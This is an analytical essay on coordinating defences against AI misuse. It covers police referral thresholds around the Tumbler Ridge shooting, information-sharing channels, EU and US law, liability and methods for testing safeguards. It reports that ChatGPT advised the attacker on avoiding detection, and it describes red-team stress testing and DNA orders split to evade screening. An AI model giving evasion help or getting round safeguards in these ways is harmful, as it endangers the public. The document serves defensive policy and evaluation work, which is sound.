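A referral is a firm's decision to tell an outsider about a particular user. The hardest part is choosing what triggers it. Suppose that a deployer's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a quarter that discuss violence, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, which requires a target, a weapon and a date, they refer 200 accounts, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including eight of the ten. The looser rule adds four attackers but also 1,796 people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 450 for each extra attacker. That may be acceptable if the police only check their records, but not if they send armed officers to every address.

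The best recipient of a warning depends on the misuse. Police can visit someone and may already know about him, but they can also do the most harm if the firm is wrong. A bank is more useful when the danger is a money transfer due to leave in an hour. Some people want independent bodies to assess threats and manage what firms share, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. Such a body could employ experts on violence, whom a small AI company can't afford.

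A referral should include enough personal data for the recipient to identify the user and judge the danger. This usually means contact details, the alarming messages and the firm's reasons for concern. A full chat history may also contain the user's medical questions and details about other people. Police can ask for more through a legal process once they have a reason to. A supplier needs much less than the police, perhaps only a warning to check one customer again.

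Speed matters most when an attack may be close. A firm can lose hours working out which police force to call in a country where it has no staff. When the misuse is slower, such as a biology project that will take months, a second reviewer has time to check the first one's judgement.

The firm should also make someone accountable for mistakes by naming the person who decides whether to refer a case and recording the reasons, even when the decision is not to refer. If a referral turns out to be wrong, the firm should tell everyone who received it. Otherwise, an innocent person may stay under suspicion at a bank or police station long after the firm has cleared him.

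### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, DW reports. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning". The company's threshold for referral at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for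 references to violence* (2026). OpenAI said it avoided referring too many people because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case and some urged managers to alert the police. In September, Mother Jones reported that the user of the banned account had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If that is right, the conversations included a possible target, though not necessarily a date or a serious plan.

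Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's judgement. The company refused to give the shooter's chat history to the British Columbia government, and the province sued it in California in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review that order (CityNews, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who are investigating the Tumbler Ridge shooting, say that every company they asked for information has complied.

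The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. She used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding detection. A ban on its own can therefore leave a deployer knowing less about a dangerous person, who may return on a new account with no history of flags.

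Other companies held further signs. The attacker had a Roblox account linked to a game about a mass shooting, and reporters attribute comments on a gore website to her. None of this proves that she was planning an attack. But only an investigator could have combined these signs, and the police had no referral from OpenAI to start from.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it will refer them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company had started to revise its criteria "several months" before the letter, but looser criteria help with an account that reviewers have already closed only if someone looks at it again. The office of Canada's AI minister said in September that OpenAI had since reviewed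 past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but that it was too early to call these measures sufficient.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the number doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, how many countries were involved or what the police did.

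Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months to act and could have checked whether they knew the household or it contained guns. But they might have visited once, found no grounds to intervene and closed the file. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

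Bruno also asks who should set the threshold. If companies had to report every disturbing conversation, they would overwhelm the police and invade many people's privacy. But if they keep their thresholds private, the public can't tell whether the system works. Bill C-34, now before Canada's Parliament, takes a middle course. It would have a new regulator issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. When a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, chatbots covered by the bill would also have to interrupt and direct the user to human help.

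The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that companies would have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. The regulator could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that unclear duties and heavy penalties give companies strong reason to do more than the law requires. Referrals carry this risk because a company that reports few may look careless even if it judged each case well. Publishing how many referrals proved mistaken would give the company some protection.

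### The channels that already exist

The largest channel carries reports of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report apparent abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and exclude the evidence they found.

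NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall partly due to companies combining related reports. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Many of the additional reports may have been of little use to investigators. According to Bloomberg, Amazon sent NCMEC a very large number of reports in 2025 about images in data it had collected to train AI, without the details needed to trace their source.

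Deciding whether to report child-abuse images is also easier than deciding whether to report violent conversations. An abuse image is usually illegal whatever the sender intended, so a company can report it without predicting what anyone will do next. A conversation about a shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or a future attacker.

Companies can also warn each other directly, instead of going through NCMEC to the police. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse online, launched Lantern for this purpose in 2023. Participating companies share signals connected with abuse, such as usernames, email addresses and web links, and each recipient investigates under its own rules. In the pilot, Meta removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages after the file-storage company Mega shared links. This is evidence that one company's warning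 can reveal misuse that another has missed, though the number of accounts removed doesn't show how many children the removals protected.

AI companies have a narrower arrangement. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards. That could help one company fix a weakness that another has found. But companies outside the Forum aren't party to the agreement, and outsiders can't judge its results because the Forum has published little about what its members exchange.

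In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. This would help network defenders, but it wouldn't alert a chemical supplier that a customer had asked a chatbot how to poison someone.

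Lantern comes closest to linking AI companies with payment firms, because the Tech Coalition has AI developers as members and has tried including payment companies in the programme. However, Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation. US banks can warn each other about suspected money laundering under a separate law that doesn't cover AI companies. No standing channel appears to connect AI companies with suppliers of chemicals or DNA. Both can report to the authorities, but their warnings about the same person can be connected only if they reach the same office and someone there compares them.

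### Objections from privacy and competition law

Fear of a police visit could stop people from asking a chatbot for help. Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham University law professor cited by TechCentral.ie, also worries that biased monitoring tools would flag members of minority groups more often. She rejects the comparison with therapists, who in some places must warn a patient's intended victim, because AI companies have neither a therapist's training nor a professional licence to lose.

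When firms share warnings, they risk creating a blacklist. If an AI company wrongly marks a chemistry student as a threat, a supplier may refuse her orders and a bank may close her account, and none of them may tell her why. Firms can reduce this risk by treating each warning as a reason to investigate, but never as sufficient reason to refuse service. Warnings should also expire after a fixed time, and the people they concern should be able to correct them.

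Technology can limit what firms reveal to each other. Two companies could convert their customers' email addresses into codes and compare only the codes to find the customers they share. Simple codes offer weak protection, because anyone with a long list of addresses can convert them the same way and look for matches. More advanced cryptographic methods avoid this problem, but they can't show whether either firm had good grounds for suspecting a customer.

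The law in many places already allows firms to make urgent referrals. US law, for example, lets communications companies give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. That rule, written long before chatbots existed, permits a warning but doesn't require one, and the law has not clearly extended a duty to warn to AI companies, according to TechCentral.ie. The article cites Bryan Choi, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, who says a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" a therapist has with a patient. This makes it hard to hold a company liable for failing to alert the police.

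Competition lawyers worry that rival companies that meet to discuss threats could also discuss prices or release dates, or agree on which customers to shut out. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and a 2015 statute explicitly protected such sharing. The statute's protection covers technical signs of a cyberattack but does not extend to a suspicion that someone wants to make a poison.

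Firms can address most of the competition concern by sharing warnings through a neutral body, leaving out commercial information, and each deciding for themselves how to respond. A group of large companies can still harm competition if smaller rivals can't join, because customers may reasonably prefer a company that hears about new threats first. Giving small firms the warnings too would be safer for everyone, even if those firms had little to contribute.

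### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

Sharing a warning is useful only if the recipient has some reason to act on it, such as a legal duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain. In the Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as an employer. A company that builds an AI product and sells it to that employer is a "provider".

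| Role in the Act | Example | Main duties that bear on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer of a leading language model | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A company that builds a recruitment tool on that model | Plan for foreseeable misuse, make the tool resist tampering, tell customers about known risks |
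| Deployer of a high-risk system | An employer that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs |

The first group has the strictest duties on misuse. A voluntary code of practice sets out how these developers can comply, and lists four risks they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. A developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues think developers have far more influence over misuse than companies further down the chain, because developers decide what to release and who gets access.

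A developer has less influence over a product that another company builds on its model. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to give such companies a "good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague. A developer could meet it with a general list of limitations, and the other company has few ways under the Act to demand more.

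The duties in the lower two rows of the table apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The classification depends largely on a product's purpose. A recruitment tool is high-risk because a biased one could harm applicants, while an ordinary writing assistant generally isn't, even though it is more useful to a fraudster. A dating app's operator who notices signs of romance fraud may have no duty under the Act to investigate, although other laws may impose one.

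Even a high-risk system can comply with the Act's security rules and still help someone who misuses it. Those rules mainly concern outsiders who tamper with the system or trick it. They cover a hacker who takes over a company's AI assistant better than a paying customer who uses the assistant's intended functions for a bad purpose. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, but it may not foresee harm that comes from combining many requests that each look innocent.

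Some companies fall outside the Act's main categories, including suppliers of the tools that AI agents use, such as browsers and payment services. AI agents are systems that act with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act leaves cooperation with these suppliers mostly to contracts. They call the result a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or responsibility for them. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, could start by pooling the information that companies must already give regulators. The Office would need enough staff to read it, and in late 2025 it had about 125 for all its work.

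### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws that focus even more closely on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that also deals mainly with developers.

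Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Californian and New York approach has an advantage, because regulators don't have to guess how people will use a product to know which rules apply. But these laws may miss smaller companies, which can also develop or run capable systems.

The laws also target catastrophes. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge and about 25 were injured, so an attack of that size falls below the threshold. Most of the frauds and fake nude images described earlier fall far below it. The laws also require nothing of banks, web hosts or chemical suppliers, whose duties come from other laws. Different officials enforce those laws, and nobody designed them to work together.

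### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when several parties could have avoided an accident, the law should generally charge its cost to whoever could have done so most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive precaution.

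The principle works well when one firm is clearly in the best position. A supplier can ask a customer why he wants a restricted chemical much more cheaply than an AI company can monitor all its users' chemistry questions. But misuse often passes through several firms that could each have stopped part of it. Suppose that a type of fraud costs victims £1 million a year. A bank could stop 60% of it for £20,000 a year, a social platform could stop 60% of what reaches it for £30,000, and an AI company could stop half for £100,000. If their safeguards fail independently, the results are as follows:

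| Who acts | Remaining losses | Cost of the added safeguard | Losses it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £1,000,000 | – | – |
| The bank | £400,000 | £20,000 | £600,000 |
| The bank and the platform | £160,000 | £30,000 | £240,000 |
| All three | £80,000 | £100,000 | £80,000 |

The bank can prevent the fraud most cheaply. If the law charges it for every loss, it will act, but the platform will have no financial reason to spend £30,000, even though that would prevent £240,000 of fraud. The bank could offer to pay the platform, but fraudsters use many platforms and many banks, so it would be hard to arrange enough of these deals. Charging a single party therefore works worst when the harm is large enough to justify several layers of safeguards.

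Dividing the losses helps, and the UK has done this between sending and receiving banks. If the bank and the platform each paid half, the platform would save £120,000 by spending £30,000 on its safeguard. If the safeguard cost £150,000, the platform would lose money on it even though society would still gain. A better rule for such cases is to require each firm to take reasonable precautions within its control, and to hold it liable if it doesn't. That also limits shirking, because a firm can't excuse itself by pointing to another firm's safeguards.

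The table also shows that an AI company's duties depend on what the bank and the platform do. Its safeguard isn't worth £100,000 if they do their part, but it prevents £500,000 of fraud if they do nothing. A regulator should therefore ask the AI company to fill the gap only when the other two can't or won't, and should count the harm to honest users whom the safeguard blocks by mistake.

Imposing liability afterwards is a poor deterrent for the gravest misuse. A small DNA supplier whose product contributed to an epidemic could pay only a tiny part of the damage before it went bankrupt, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. The law has to require screening in advance, with inspections to enforce it. A developer that publishes its model's weights raises a similar problem. It may have been able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost before release, but it can do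 almost nothing afterwards, so the law has to require it to test the model before publication.

Tumbler Ridge is a harder case. OpenAI had already paid for the monitoring and human review, so one more phone call would have taken little effort. Counting only that call, OpenAI was the party that could most easily have prevented the attack. But the company could not have known in June 2025 that this account belonged to a future attacker, so the full burden includes every similar referral, the police time spent on them and the distress of people who meant no harm. If courts hold AI companies liable for attacks they fail to report but not for mistaken referrals, the companies will report far too many people. It would be fairer to hold a company responsible for following a published procedure with reasonable care, whether its mistake was to refer someone or to stay silent.

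## Testing the whole arrangement

Nobody can tell whether a set of safeguards is good enough without first saying what it is supposed to achieve. A useful claim names the misuse, the kind of person who might attempt it, and how rare or difficult the safeguards should make it. For example:

- Someone with a phone, £20 and a photograph of a classmate cannot get a fake nude of her within an hour of starting to search.
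- The chance that anyone without laboratory training, and with less than $30,000 to spend, carries out a biological attack this year is below one in 1,000.

An investigator could check most of the claim about fake nudes in an afternoon. Nobody can safely test the claim about biological attacks, so investigators have to estimate whether it holds, using evidence about separate steps.

Both claims cover every firm that might refuse. An AI company usually makes a narrower claim about the risk its own model adds, and that claim can be true even if the total danger is high. A good claim also includes a limit on mistaken refusals.

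### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that AI developers judge their safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and any assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks tells customers how to behave, so the developer has to restate it as something the safeguards must stop.
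2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep misusers from getting access at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example by hiring people to attack them. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new methods of attack will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

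The institute wrote these steps for AI developers, but a bank or a chemical supplier could follow them too. The steps set no standard for how strong the evidence must be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Current tests mostly examine the model's own safeguards and cover access controls and monitoring after release less fully. GovAI also wants developers to report on each major version of a service separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.

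### Turning a misuser's effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help beginners cause large-scale harm. The misuser it describes has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, but is determined enough to spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

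Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help someone would need to misuse the model. Testers, known as a red team, then try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards) and records how long the testers took. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their record. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts past the customer checks.

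The result is a curve showing how many hours a person must spend getting round the safeguards to obtain a given number of answers. To turn those hours into risk, the developer also needs estimates of:

- the number of attempts a year (a)
- the average damage from a successful attempt (D)
- how long people persist before they give up, as a distribution f(t)
- the chance of success after a time t, both without the assistant and with an unprotected one, p(t)

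The annual risk in each situation is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The risk the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing the misuser down. Suppose he needs r answers and would normally make Q requests a day. With an unprotected assistant this takes r/Q days. If getting round the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then:

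p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

He has the same chance of success as before, but success would come later, and by then he may have given up. The table illustrates this with invented figures for ten attempts a year, assuming that the safeguards double the time he needs.

| How long the person persists | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
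|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Someone who persists for a year with the protected assistant gets only as far as he would in six months with the unprotected one, which cuts his chance of success from 15% to 5%. The unprotected assistant adds 0.29 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.06, or about one every 17 years. The developer multiplies the 0.06 by the damage per success and compares the result with the limit it has set.

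Clymer and colleagues cover only safeguards on a developer's own service, but their formula can also account for outside gatekeepers, who can reduce the chance of success or the damage. If suppliers' checks halved every chance of success in the table, the total with the protected assistant would fall from 0.09 to 0.045. The halving would include the 0.03 that exists without the assistant, which the AI company's safeguards could never remove.

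### The assumptions that carry the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
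- Safeguards don't change which requests misusers make or their order.
- A misuser needs only a fixed number of answers a day and gains little from more.

The fixed number of attempts looks like the most doubtful assumption. A capable assistant might tempt people who would never have tried without it, and 50 attempts instead of 10 would multiply every total in the table by five. Attempts also aren't independent if one person finds a way round the safeguards and posts it online. And a misuser who meets a refusal may take the question to another company's model and avoid much of the delay the safeguards were meant to cause.

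The testers also have to be at least as capable as the misusers they represent. The imaginary developer pays them for each success, gives them no shares in the company, and lets them search for known methods of attack, as a misuser would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would give testers further advantages, because a real misuser may put in much more effort than they do. Testers might get a full description of the safeguards, or face a deliberately weakened version. They should also work separately from the people who built the safeguards, to avoid missing the same weaknesses.

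Shah and colleagues think that testers can already measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this measurement to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues try to relate the two, and call their result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Choosing the most pessimistic value for every input isn't a good solution, because a company that keeps getting false alarms from its own estimate will stop taking it seriously.

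The calculation is probably more useful for planning a response than for predicting deaths. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because misusers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time.

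That works only for slow misuse, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster kinds as an open question. For fake nudes, it makes more sense to measure how quickly and cheaply someone can get one.

### What a test of one layer can prove

Outside gatekeepers can test their safeguards too, although a pass always leaves something unproven.

| Layer | Test | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusals | Experts try to get answers to harmful requests | That a new method would fail, or that the same model is equally well protected elsewhere |
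| Suppliers of materials | A tester with no good reason to buy places an order | That the supplier would refuse a more convincing buyer, or recognise its part of an order split between firms |
| Payment firms | A tester applies for an account for a forbidden business | That the firm would notice if an approved merchant changed its business or borrowed another merchant's account |
| Social platforms | A tester puts a harmless picture on the blocklist, then uploads copies | That the platform would catch a newly made picture |
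| Staff who handle warnings | They act out a realistic case, preferably at a weekend | That they would recognise a real warning among hundreds of false ones |

A failed test usually proves more than a passed one. If one unsuitable buyer gets a dangerous product, the supplier's check has failed. But if the supplier refuses all of 20 independent test orders, it could still be filling as many as about 14% of such orders, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row.

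Even an easy test can be informative when firms fail it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, sets a minimum standard for how well models block selected, widely available attacks on their safeguards against weapons and hacking requests. Several leading models did not meet it. Developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, so FAR.AI expects safeguards against other misuse to be weak as well.

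A test of filters should also include honest requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) pairs disguised biological threats with routine research tasks and reports on 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The models missed many threats, and safeguards blocked a lot of legitimate work.

DNA suppliers are the clearest example of how one safeguard can pass its own test while the overall arrangement fails. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test of the software that screens DNA orders, in which every program caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. Yet in the test purchases described earlier, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of dangerous DNA.

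*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports that only one of the 36 suppliers that sold to the researchers asked for evidence that the work was authorised, and only for one of the two dangerous materials. For most suppliers, the researchers could not tell whether the screening software had missed the sequences or staff had seen the alert and shipped anyway. Several members of the industry's screening consortium later said they had detected the sequences but shipped the pieces because each was legal and harmless by itself.

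The software test would therefore have made these firms look much better than they were, because the failure often came after detection. The purchases also involved disguised orders and earlier software, so the two results are not directly comparable. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) dates the purchases to October 2023, more than two years before the paper appeared, so some suppliers may have improved since.

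A series of test purchases would be more informative if it varied the buyers as well as the orders. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project by the US engineering biology consortium EBRC, is designed this way. If a supplier refuses a suspicious buyer but sells the same sequence to one who looks respectable, the refusal came from its customer check. A supplier that refuses both is probably acting on its sequence check.

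The same idea could work for payment firms. A tester could apply once openly as a forbidden business and once behind a harmless-looking shop, to see whether the firm checks what merchants sell or only reads their forms. In all such tests, testers should use harmless pictures or pictures of adults who have consented, and should arrange any orders for dangerous materials with the authorities in advance.

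### Tests that cross layers

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which safeguard is weak, while joint tests can reveal problems in how safeguards interact, even when each works properly. An outer safeguard can also hide how well an inner one works. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the AI companies' outer filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the model for it to accept or refuse. To test the inner safeguard, testers have to switch off the outer one.

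The easiest joint test can be done on paper. The assessor crosses out one safeguard, traces the misuser's route again, and asks what would still stop him. For a biological attack, crossing out the AI company's filters represents the misuser switching to an open-weight model. The remaining barriers are the DNA suppliers' checks and his own lack of skill. Crossing out the suppliers' checks as well represents him finding a firm that doesn't screen. If removing one safeguard leaves no barrier that has passed a test, the arrangement depends on that safeguard, however many others are on the list.

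The assessor can then look for causes of failure that layers share by listing what each layer relies on: its owner, software, training data, written rules, outside contractors and legal powers. Anything listed for more than one layer needs a closer look.

Layers can share a commercial weakness as well as a technical one. Consortium members told Edison and colleagues that they could not demand proof of authorisation without losing customers to less careful firms. A law might fix that, though better software would not. After French rules on pieces of dangerous DNA became widely known in 2024, more suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including firms that had earlier turned down free ones.

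An assessor can test the connections between layers by following one warning from the first person who sees it to the last person who could act on it. At each stage, the assessor records who received the warning, how long they took, whether they understood it, and what they were allowed to do. At Tumbler Ridge, the warning went no further than OpenAI's decision to ban the account. Edison and colleagues found a similar break when they reordered from eight of the suppliers, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have discussed the earlier purchases with those firms. This time they didn't disguise the orders. All eight firms shipped them, and none checked the buyer's identity or reported the attempt.

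### A scorecard for two misuses

The scorecards below rate the evidence about each layer, not how well the layer works. "Measured" means outsiders have tested the layer or a clearly defined part of it. "Partly measured" means the evidence is indirect, old or limited to a few cases. "Unmeasured" means no study discussed so far shows how much misuse the layer stops, although a firm may have unpublished results.

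For a paid service that makes nude images of real people:

| Layer | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' refusals and data filtering | Unmeasured | Operators can use open-weight image models, and no figure shows how many fail to find a suitable one |
| Model hosts | Partly measured | Many models that disappeared from their original host were still available from one archive |
| Web hosts and delivery firms | Partly measured | Researchers know who serves the sites, but have seen few refusals |
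| Search engines and advertisers | Partly measured | Researchers have traced visits, but not the effect of hiding the sites |
| App stores | Partly measured | Common searches found the apps in March 2026 but not in June |
| Payment firms | Partly measured | Refusals hurt sellers of pirated software and online attacks, but over a decade ago |
| Platforms that remove images | Unmeasured | The forum studies predate the 48-hour deadline |

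For a chemical or biological attack:

| Layer | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' data filtering | Partly measured | It resisted retraining in small models, but undoing it may be cheap |
| Deployers' classifiers | Partly measured | Most published rates come from the developers themselves |
| Deployers' customer checks | Unmeasured | Companies publish their rules, but no rate at which unsuitable customers get through |
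| DNA screening software | Measured | Laird and colleagues' blind test, though redesigned sequences are harder to catch |
| DNA suppliers' whole process | Measured | Edison and colleagues' purchases, which 36 of 38 suppliers failed |
| Chemical suppliers | Unmeasured | Counts of suspicious orders don't show how many sellers miss |
| Warnings between AI companies and suppliers | Unmeasured | No standing channel appears to exist |

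The claim at the start of this section does not hold for the image-abuse arrangement. This is clear even without a leak rate for every layer, because nudify sites are easy to find and usually free to try. Better measurements would mainly help to decide which firm should act next. A timed search for these sites, repeated the same way every month and stopped before any upload, would show whether refusals by search engines, hosts and payment firms were making them harder to reach.

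A lack of biological attacks is much weaker evidence of success, because very few people attempt them. Most beginners in the laboratory trial failed, but their lack of skill is not a safeguard that anyone controls. For harm on this scale, an assessor should treat a layer as absent until someone tests it. By that rule, little in the table justifies confidence. The DNA suppliers' checks are an obvious place to spend money first, because they already have a working test and a known failure.

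IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of DNA suppliers must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening could work below 100% because a misuser who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks discovery at each one. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. This could easily give false comfort, because screening 80% of orders doesn't mean that 80% of suppliers screen.

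The results of a single round of purchases also go out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier with US customers to carry out screening, backed by audits and mock attacks. Regular tests of that kind would show whether suppliers were improving, which the 2023 purchases cannot.

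### When to reopen the judgement

An assessor should decide in advance which events will trigger a new assessment, because a firm that has just launched a product will be tempted to explain them away. The most important are these:

- A new open-weight model can do what only closed models could do before. Any estimate that relied on a deployer's filters then no longer applies to people who download the new model.
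- A law lapses or loses its inspectors, as happened with the US chemical security programme.
- A supplier leaves a screening scheme, or a new one starts selling without checks.
- A developer connects its model to new tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents and specialised biology software may together have abilities that do not show up when testers examine either one alone.
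- A way round a safeguard becomes public, or cheap enough for a beginner to buy. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer watches black-market prices for this reason.
- One company buys another, or two firms adopt the same screening software, so that layers which used to be separate now share a weakness.

Each event needs a named person to watch for it, a deadline for the new assessment based on how quickly the misuse can happen, and a default action if the assessment is late. An AI company can restrict access to its model until it finishes the assessment. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model, so the default action has to be a warning to the suppliers, banks or network defenders who can still refuse requests.
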